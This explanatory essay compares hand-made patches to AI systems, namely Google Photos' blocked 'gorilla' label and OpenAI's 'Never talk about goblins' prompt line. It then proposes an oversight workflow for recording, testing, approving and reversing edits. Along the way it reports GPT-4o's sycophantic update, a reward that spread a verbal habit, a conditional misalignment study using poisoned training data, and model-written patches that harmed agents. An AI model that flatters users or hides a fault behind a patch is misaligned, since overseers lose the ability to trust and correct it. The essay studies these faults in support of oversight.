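| Photo | Scores | No filter | Word always blocked | Word blocked if the app detects a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gorilla at the zoo | gorilla 0.95, person 0.02 | "gorilla" | no label | "gorilla" |
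| Two Black friends, detected as people | gorilla 0.85, person 0.90 | "gorilla", "person" | "person" | "person" |
| Two Black friends, not detected | gorilla 0.85, person 0.30 | "gorilla" | no label | "gorilla" |

The narrower filter keeps the zoo photo searchable, but it fails in the last row because, unlike the complete block, it relies on the same model to detect people in the photo. A model trained on too few photos of Black people is especially likely to miss them.

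For the same reason, improving the model wouldn't remove the block. Even if retraining lowered the friends' gorilla scores to 0.01, the app would still give the zoo photo no label.

### Searching for apes in 2018 and 2023

WIRED searched 40,000 images, including many of animals, for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The New York Times used 44 images in 2023.

| Search term | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
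|---|---|---|
| Gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon, orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Gibbon, marmoset | Found | Not reported |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

The side effect had therefore grown. Forty-four images is a small sample, but Google confirmed to The New York Times that it had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. That block would not cover lemurs, which are primates but neither monkeys nor apes.

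In 2018 the block evidently applied to specific words, since WIRED's journalists could find capuchin and colobus monkeys as long as they left out the word "monkey". They also uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, some of which came up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". A Google spokesperson told WIRED that the company had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident, and that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

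The model could probably recognise the animals. When The New York Times showed a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-recognition tool, Lens didn't name the animal but returned similar-looking photos of other gorillas. Apple's photo app couldn't find most primates either. A search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment.

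### Google Photos in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these searches in 2026. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* says the block remains nearly a decade later, but the page is undated. Google has also changed the search itself. It began rolling out Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models, in September 2024, and since March 2026 it has let users switch back to the older search, according to Tom's Guide's *Google caves, lets people search Google Photos without AI*. Google still calls the new version experimental in *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*.

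ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or poor search. The article also mentions a complaint unrelated to primates, that Ask Photos no longer finds specific text in pictures.

Google Photos still blocks some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that Ask Photos returns nothing for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", even where the drug is legal. Searching for "hemp" brings up the pictures, and "beer" and "cigarette" also work. Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety filters handle a search of one's own photos like a chatbot request, but this doesn't explain why the older search also fails, as the user who reported the problem says it does. As with the capuchins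 in 2018, users can get around the filter with another word, but those who don't know one may think their photos are missing.

### The case for a crude block

In 2015 Google could block a word at once, but collecting more photos, retraining the model and testing it would take much longer. Without a block, more people could open the app during that time and find themselves labelled as animals. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She weighed how often anyone needs to find a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype.

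The number of photos strengthens her argument. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each had stored 1,000 photos of people, a model that made this mistake once in a billion photos would still have made it 500 times.

It would also be hard to show that a model was that reliable. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* test photos is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a tester would need about 3 billion photos without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in a billion. No practical test could have shown that the model met that standard, which may be one reason the block lasted so long. In 2023, Google's spokesman gave a reason similar to Mitchell's, saying that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

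However, blocking the word "gorilla" in Photos could not prevent similar mistakes in other Google products. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 test in which a Google image service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, according to a person familiar with the matter. Google fixed that fault before customers could use the feature.

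Mitchell's argument is therefore strongest in the first weeks, when the alternative is to leave the offensive label in place. After eight years, the alternatives included a better model with a narrower filter. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision, thought Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from people but not want to risk their reputations on it.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

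OpenAI's fault was much less harmful and harder to notice. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a system prompt with instructions to be enthusiastic about science and use language playfully. OpenAI also trained its models to perform the personality by rewarding answers in that style.

OpenAI first measured the problem after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company was checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how rare "goblin" had been before, and it did not find the increases especially alarming.

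The habit was more obvious after GPT-5.4 appeared in March 2026, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The system prompt alone might have caused that, since it asked for playfulness. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

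OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Training had changed weights that the model uses in every conversation, and nothing confined the change to the Nerdy personality.

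Then developers reused the models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can amplify a habit. In RLHF with a drift penalty of strength *β*, the best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If answers that mention a goblin score higher by Δ and are otherwise no different, training multiplies their odds by e^(Δ/*β*). Suppose this factor is 3 and 1% of answers initially mention a goblin. Training raises that share to 2.9%. If the next model learns this share from the old model's answers and then trains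 on the same reward, the share rises to 8.3%. Repeating the process with a third model raises it to 21%.

If the developers drop the reward before training the third model but keep the old answers, the share stays at 8.3%. If they also delete nine out of ten answers that mention goblins, it falls to about 0.9%. Removing the reward stops the growth, but a model can still learn the habit from the old answers.

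OpenAI has good but indirect evidence that the Nerdy reward was the starting point. The comparison of scores and the parallel rise both fit this explanation. Training a copy of the model without the reward would test it directly, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

### Three remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Retiring it changed the product but not the model's weights. If the former Nerdy users had moved to other personalities and received answers like everyone else's, mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The remaining third came from conversations that had never used the Nerdy prompt.

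For future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. This addresses the cause, but the filter has to be selective, because deleting every text that mentions an animal would also remove biology lessons and fairy tales.

It also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. The instruction, reproduced in Willison (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins", then names the other creatures found in the training data and extends the ban to all animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

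Unlike Google's block, the instruction has an exception, and the model has to judge when it applies. A programmer writing a game about ogres should still get help, but someone who would understand an algorithm better if it were compared to ants may not get that comparison. The instruction also works only if the model follows it. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias* mentions a user who said the goblin talk continued after the update, though a single report can't show how often this happens.

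### Guessing the cause from the instruction

The instruction became public in late April 2026, because OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that it appeared twice in the prompt. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, inferred that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He was right, but he could not have worked out the cause from the wording.

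*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to find the cause by experiment before OpenAI explained it. Five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 each answered a question about fantasy and adventure ten times without a system prompt. Only 2 of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.5. The post treated these and similar results as evidence against RLHF as the cause and suggested that a state that coding personas sometimes bring out was more likely.

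Fifty answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of 50 will contain no mention about 60% of the time. The habit also showed up mostly in metaphors, which a model has little reason to use when answering a single short question. OpenAI also had its production traffic and training records to work with, including the reward scores.

The same post reports a possible side effect of the Codex prompt. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten without a system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers out of ten to ten. The ban on mentioning goblins would be a surprising cause, and the test doesn't show that it was the cause, because it added the whole prompt. Comparing the full prompt with a copy that lacks only the goblin lines would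 isolate the ban's effect.

OpenAI's explanation includes a short command for running that test. The command copies the instructions, deletes every line mentioning goblins and starts Codex with the rest.

### Models after GPT-5.5

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published goblin counts for any later model, so it is unclear how well the new reward and the filtered data worked. Its guide for developers, *Using GPT-6*, warns that GPT-6 Astra may repeat certain phrases from one session to the next and suggests a list of expressions to forbid, including "delve" and "it's worth noting". The list includes no creatures, which is consistent with a successful repair, but a guide to common problems might leave out a rare one. OpenAI also still recommends written bans for verbal habits that remain after training.

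Such bans can accumulate. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that shorter system prompts raised scores in its internal coding tests by 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI compared whole prompts, so the result doesn't show that one sentence about goblins does any harm. But OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and that unclear or conflicting instructions can make it stop work early. A line written for GPT-5.5 may therefore affect a later model more strongly, even if that model no longer has the habit the line was meant to stop. XCON's maintainers had a similar problem with rules that compensated for faults in other rules.

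### What each patch left visible

Users could not tell that Google had blocked a label, because a search for gorillas returned the same empty page as a search for something they had never photographed. Journalists had to test the app with prepared photo collections to establish which words were blocked. The block also removed a source of evidence about the model. Google pointed out to WIRED that users could report wrong labels, but they could not report a label that the app never showed. Google told The New York Times that it had diversified its image collections, but people outside the company could not check whether this had fixed the original fault.

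The goblin instruction was easier to question because anyone could read it. OpenAI published its explanation within days of the first jokes about it. The instruction could still have hidden the fault from OpenAI if staff had judged GPT-5.5 only by its answers in Codex, but they also counted creature words in production traffic and searched the training data. Codex users can delete the line and see what the model does without it. Google Photos users can't remove the block on the label, so only Google can find out whether its current model would repeat the mistake of 2015.

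## Fitting hand edits into an oversight workflow

Whenever an organisation makes an edit, it can plan for checks like the one Codex users could run on the goblin instruction. The table sets out one procedure. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, so the last column gives the support for each step.

| Step | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the fault and store the cases | Without a failing case, nobody can tell whether the edit worked | Long use, as the cornerstone cases of ripple-down rules |
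| 2. Decide whether the edit is a stopgap or the repair | A stopgap needs an end date and somebody working on the cause | Case histories |
| 3. Choose where to make it | The place limits what the edit can affect and how to undo it | Experiments on each place, but none comparing them all |
| 4. Record it | Other people will have to test, explain or remove it | Proposal |
| 5. Test it | A correct edit can still break other answers | Statistical theory, simulations and experiments |
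| 6. Release it gradually | Customers ask things that testers don't | One well-documented case, in which it failed |
| 7. Test again after every training run | Training can undo an edit | Experiments |
| 8. Reapply it, retire it or turn it into training data | Old edits pile up and can conflict with new models | Partly tested |

### From a complaint to a recorded edit

Suppose a customer complains that the airline's chatbot promised a refund after travel. An engineer first asks the question again in several wordings, repeating each one because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the wrong answer appears in 14 of 20 attempts, the engineer has a baseline error rate and a set of failing cases to keep. If it never appears, the cause may be something the engineer left out, such as the customer's earlier messages.

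An edit is a repair if it corrects the cause, such as a wrong deadline in a hand-written rule. If the chatbot learned the old policy from outdated documents, a new line in the system prompt is only a stopgap, and somebody still has to replace the documents. The ban on goblins was also a stopgap, as was the new system prompt OpenAI gave GPT-4o until the company could withdraw the flattering update. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

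As for the place, a sensible default is the one that is easiest to undo and still covers the fault. For one refund policy, that is a prompt line or a filter. A weight edit makes more sense if other people will run the model without the airline's prompt. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Offers bereavement refunds after travel, in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Purpose | State that customers must apply before travel |
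| Scope | Bereavement fares only, with student and medical fares unchanged |
| Edit | The exact prompt line and the model version it applies to |
| People | Author, approver and the person responsible for the repair |
| Tests | The 20 stored attempts, new paraphrases, other fares, safety questions |
| How to undo it | Delete the line |
| Expiry | The next fine-tuning run or 31 March, whichever comes first |

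On the expiry date, somebody has to justify keeping the edit. Without a date, it stays until somebody remembers to question it.

### An acceptance test for smaller trees

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune the kind of tree that INTERPRETER distils from a trained network. Their trees have up to 1,024 leaves, too many for a person to follow. Their algorithm runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and runs the policy again. Because a rarely visited node can be crucial, the algorithm rejects the cut if the reward falls too far, then tries each half of the batch separately. It records every accepted cut, so a reader can see how each one affected the reward.

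Ringer and Tokic call their acceptance rule a non-inferiority test. Such a test accepts a new version only if the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. According to *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), it suits changes made for a benefit that the score doesn't capture, such as a model that is easier to interpret. Let *D* be the new average score minus the old one, *s* the standard error of that difference and *ε* the margin. With 95% confidence, the edit passes if

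*D* − 1.645*s* > −*ε*

On a simulated moon landing, the full tree scored 236.5 on average and a version with 32 leaves scored 206.4, a loss of about 30 points. The reported spreads around these averages are about 95 and 91 points. Suppose these are standard deviations, each average comes from 100 landings, and the overseer will tolerate a loss of up to 47 points, or 20%. The standard error of the difference is then about 13, and the loss could plausibly be as large as 30 + 1.645 × 13, or about 52 points, so the small tree fails. With 400 landings each, the standard error halves, the upper limit on the loss falls to 41 points, and the same tree passes.

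Ringer and Tokic's actual rule is looser. It compares average rewards without a confidence limit, so a few lucky landings can decide the result. It also allows a small loss at every step, down to a floor. With a starting score of 200, a step of 5% and a floor at 70%, each cut may lower the score by 10, so six acceptable cuts can lower it by 30%, to 140. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, warn that such tolerances accumulate over repeated releases. One of their remedies is to compare every version with a fixed reference. The airline would then compare each new chatbot with the last one it fully tested instead of the previous day's version.

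The airline should also set the margin before anyone sees the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points to compare accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

### Mistakes that let a bad edit through

A common shortcut is to release an edit if tests find no significant harm, but this makes edits easier to release when the data are poor. Zhang and colleagues describe an update that lowers a score by 20 points, when the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. It would be released 56% of the time under the shortcut, but less than once in 1,000 times under the non-inferiority test.

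The gap grows when testers check many groups of questions separately, as the airline should do for refunds, baggage and seats. In a simulation with 32 groups of 512 cases each, one group was slightly past the tolerance. With the shortcut, adjusted to avoid false alarms across so many groups, the harmful model was released in 99.7% of trials. When every group had to pass a non-inferiority test, it was released in 2.6%.

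Engineers can also defeat a well-designed test by rewording an edit until it passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 harmful candidates. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when they divided the permitted error among the candidates. Variants of one edit resemble each other more than these simulated candidates did, so the real effect is probably smaller. The airline should still reserve some test questions that engineers don't use while adjusting the edit.

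Strict tests also block good changes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the test rejected every update, including some that raised average accuracy from 94.8% to more than 95%. It had only about 36 test images per digit, too few to rule out a loss of accuracy on any single digit. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a different acceptance test for model updates, kept between 34% and 80% of the worthwhile updates that a naive rule accepted. An airline that needs to stop false refund promises tonight can't wait for thousands of test cases, which is another reason to begin with an edit it can delete.

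*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reduces the work by having people judge only the cases where the old and new models give different answers. Cases where the answers match add nothing to the difference between the models. If two versions of the chatbot disagree on 300 of 10,000 questions, staff can judge just those 300. This is simplest for answers such as "refund" and "no refund". Two long replies rarely match word for word, so somebody must first decide whether they mean the same thing.

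### What 300 clean tests show

An average can hide a rare failure that the airline can't accept. If *n* independent tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, by the same calculation used earlier for photo labels. Three hundred clean tests therefore give a limit of about 1%. If customers ask 10,000 questions about bereavement fares in a year, there could still be up to about 100 false promises.

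Zhang and colleagues report a similar limit for their simulations. They saw no harmful release in 4,000 trials of each search method, and give an upper limit of 0.092% on the rate. This is higher than the 0.075% the 3/*n* rule would give because they use a stricter, two-sided interval.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question mostly repeat the same test. A random sample of questions that customers have asked would be better.

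### Release, and the next training run

OpenAI began a gradual release of the GPT-4o update with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It released the update to everyone over a Thursday and Friday, and the sycophancy was clear by Sunday.

The trial failed because users' approval was the wrong measure for flattery. It would also be wrong for the refund fault, since a customer who has just been promised money will probably give the chatbot a thumbs-up, so staff would have to read a sample of the answers. OpenAI thinks the flattery came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so the airline should test its edits together as well as one at a time.

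After each training run, the airline repeats the stored tests, because finding an edit in the weights doesn't show that it still works. Suppose it has made ten weight edits, and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving a run. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, after one run and 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, after three. On average, about seven survive three runs. For a 95% chance of keeping all ten through three runs, each edit would need a 99.8% chance of surviving each run.

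Edits in the same layer may well fail together. If all ten always survived or failed together, the chance of keeping all of them for three runs would be 73% instead of 4%. But the 90% chance of an edit surviving each run may also be too high. In Wen and Zhang's test on Llama3-8B, one round of instruction training left 37% to 82% of edited facts intact, depending on the editing method.

If an edit has failed and the repair isn't ready, the engineer reapplies it. A weight edit has to be recalculated, since the original calculation used the old weights. If the stored cases now pass with the edit switched off, the airline can consider retiring it. *Sports Agent* (2026), a data-analysis system that revises the software around its own model, uses different standards for additions and removals. A new behaviour must improve results by more than the noise, while a simplification only has to avoid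 making them meaningfully worse. The system tests all the removals together on held-out tasks, because their combined effect may differ from their separate effects and a component that seems useless may matter in rare cases.

The third option is to add the stored questions, with correct answers, to the next training set. The airline should hold some back and test the new model on them without the edit. If it passes, training has replaced the edit. This worked for ripple-down rules, where a relearned tree kept the corrections whose cases were in its data, but nobody has tested it systematically for edits to language models.

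### Undoing an edit

Deleting a prompt line removes it completely. The airline can undo a weight edit by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but it then loses all later edits and training. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tried a second edit that restores the old answer. On GPT-J, this made the old answer more likely than the edited one again in 99.9% of cases for ROME and 99.7% for MEMIT.

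It is less clear whether the rest of the model recovers. When Caddeo and colleagues edited GPT-J by fine-tuning one layer, the model got 10.2% of neighbouring facts right after the edit and 99.3% after the reversal. The second figure seems to overstate the recovery, because CounterFact's neighbouring facts share the edited fact's original answer. For the fact that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French, for example, the neighbours are other French speakers. A reversal that made the model answer "French" too readily would still score well on this test.

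The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, suggests that some damage remained. It was typically 2.1% above the original after the edit and 7.9% above it after the reversal. ROME changed perplexity by less than 0.2% in 95% of cases, but four of 1,000 edits made the model collapse. Reversing those edits didn't repair it, and in two of the four cases perplexity rose further. The same four facts caused the collapse in both models tested, and all concerned places, such as Chicago's twin city.

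It may still be possible to reverse a ROME edit when nobody has the old weights or a record of the edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and removed the largest. ROME adds a strong signal to the matrix, and that signal tends to end up in the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, removing the largest piece restored the original answer for 87% of edits, and removing the 11 largest restored it for 94%. The best restoration rates for the other models were 80% for both GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5.

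This method removes all edits to the matrix, including good ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, instead shrink selected entries within the large pieces. They made 100 CounterFact edits, then tried to undo 50 and keep the rest. They compared this with removing all 100 edits and with using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back. The table shows how often the model gave the intended next word.

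| Edits and method of undoing them | 50 undone edits: matches original model | 50 kept edits: matches edited model |
|---|---|---|
| ROME on GPT-2 XL: remove everything | 95% | 21% |
| ROME on GPT-2 XL: edit back | 85% | 85% |
| ROME on GPT-2 XL: selective shrinking | 96% | 74% |
| MEMIT on Llama3-8B: remove everything | 61% | 24% |
| MEMIT on Llama3-8B: edit back | 59% | 77% |
| MEMIT on Llama3-8B: selective shrinking | 59% | 55% |

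On ZsRE, selective shrinking usually kept more of the other edits than editing back did, but in every row above, undoing half the edits damaged some of the rest. If the model hasn't been trained since, it would be safer to start from the saved original and apply only the edits the airline still wants. This requires a complete record of the edits.

The same traces can reveal an unrecorded edit. Youssef and colleagues trained models to predict the new answer from the edited matrix alone. For ROME edits, the predictions were correct 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The training needed 600 matrices with known edits. An airline that has kept its approved weights can detect any change far more easily by comparing the files, though this won't show what the change was for.

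### Patches written by models

A model can also write the edits. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to patch an agent's harness while the agent's weights stayed fixed. The harness is the software that assembles what the agent's model sees, passes on its actions and returns the results. The trained model reads a batch of failures and writes short pieces of code, each of which can act at one of four points: the start of a task, before the agent decides, before its action takes effect, and after the result comes back.

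The software first checks that a patch is valid. The agent then repeats every task in the batch, including those it had already completed, and the patch writer is trained on the change in the agent's average reward. Across tests in an online shop, a simulated household and databases, the agent's average success rate rose from 44.3% to 53.6%. In the shop, for example, the agent had bought a hairpiece without choosing the colour the customer wanted. One patch blocked purchases until the agent had selected all the required options, and successes in that batch rose from two in ten to five in ten.

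Patches from models without this training were much less reliable. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 39 valid patches for the household tasks, of which 21 did harm, 12 helped and 6 made no difference. One cut successes from seven in ten to none. It forced the agent to put down the first of two objects before it had collected the second, overriding decisions the agent had been making correctly. The diagnosis behind the patch looked plausible, so a reviewer who only read it might well have approved the patch.

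Rerunning the failed tasks isn't enough either, because a patch may fix only those. Shao and colleagues therefore had their patch writer work from ten failures in each setting and tested its patches on 1,270 other tasks. Success rose by 8.9 points, while patches from two much larger models that hadn't been trained to write them lowered it by 4.3 and 0.4 points. An average gain can still hide losses. One patch for household tasks fixed six failures but broke a task that had succeeded, and in a safety-critical system that one loss might matter more than the six gains.

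After fine-tuning the agent, Shao and colleagues trained a new patch writer for it, which raised success from 59.2% to 64.2%. This result doesn't show whether patches written for the old agent would still help the new one. Model-written patches need a record and an expiry date like any other edit, and perhaps need them more, because a model can produce patches faster than people can review them.

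### Does a patch hide the deeper fault?

The main objection to hand edits is that they can remove a symptom and leave its cause. Once the chatbot stops promising refunds, the complaints stop too, and the airline may never learn that the chatbot also invents rules about baggage fees.

*Conditional misalignment* shows that a model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in other contexts. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Mixing in harmless data is training, not a hand edit, but a hand edit aimed at a few known prompts seems at least as likely to leave such a fault in place.

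However, the remedies tested in the same study often removed the misbehaviour in ordinary use and made it less frequent when the cues were present, so an incomplete fix can still prevent harm. Leaving a fault visible as a warning sign also harms customers who rely on a false promise while engineers look for the cause.

The airline can also patch the model without losing evidence of the fault. If a filter blocks false refund promises and logs each one, staff can use the log to count how often the model still makes the mistake, probably more completely than they could from complaints. With a prompt line or a weight edit, the airline can keep an unpatched copy, run it on a sample of real questions and have staff read the answers without sending them to customers. Both proposals cost money, but they answer much of the objection where the airline can recognise the fault.

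Hand edits work less well for related faults that nobody has thought of, so the engineer should look for such faults before patching. If an airline's chatbot gets only bereavement refunds wrong, a patch probably won't hide a wider problem. If the chatbot also invents baggage fees and seat rules, the refund error is one example of a habit, and the airline should treat the patch as a stopgap however well it works.

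### Who makes and approves edits

OpenAI launched the flattering update despite its testers' doubts because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It then committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. It also committed to letting problems such as hallucination or personality block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the usage figures look good. For the airline, this means somebody other than the edit's author must be able to stop it without proving harm with numbers.

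The rest of the division of work is a proposal. The pathologists who used ripple-down rules could add corrections alone because the software limited where each new rule applied and showed them stored cases it might affect. A prompt line or a weight edit has no such limit, so a fares specialist should confirm the policy and a second engineer should check the scope and the tests. In an emergency, the engineer on duty could add a prompt line or a filter alone, if it expires within a few days unless somebody else approves it. Weight edits are harder to undo and should wait for the second person.

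A model that writes patches should not approve them, and its permissions can depend on what a patch may do. In the database tasks, Shao and colleagues let a patch give advice or block an action, but not rewrite a query or force a final answer. Gemini's worst patch caused harm by forcing actions. An airline might let tested patches that only add advice go live automatically, and require a person's approval for any that issue a refund or cancel a booking.
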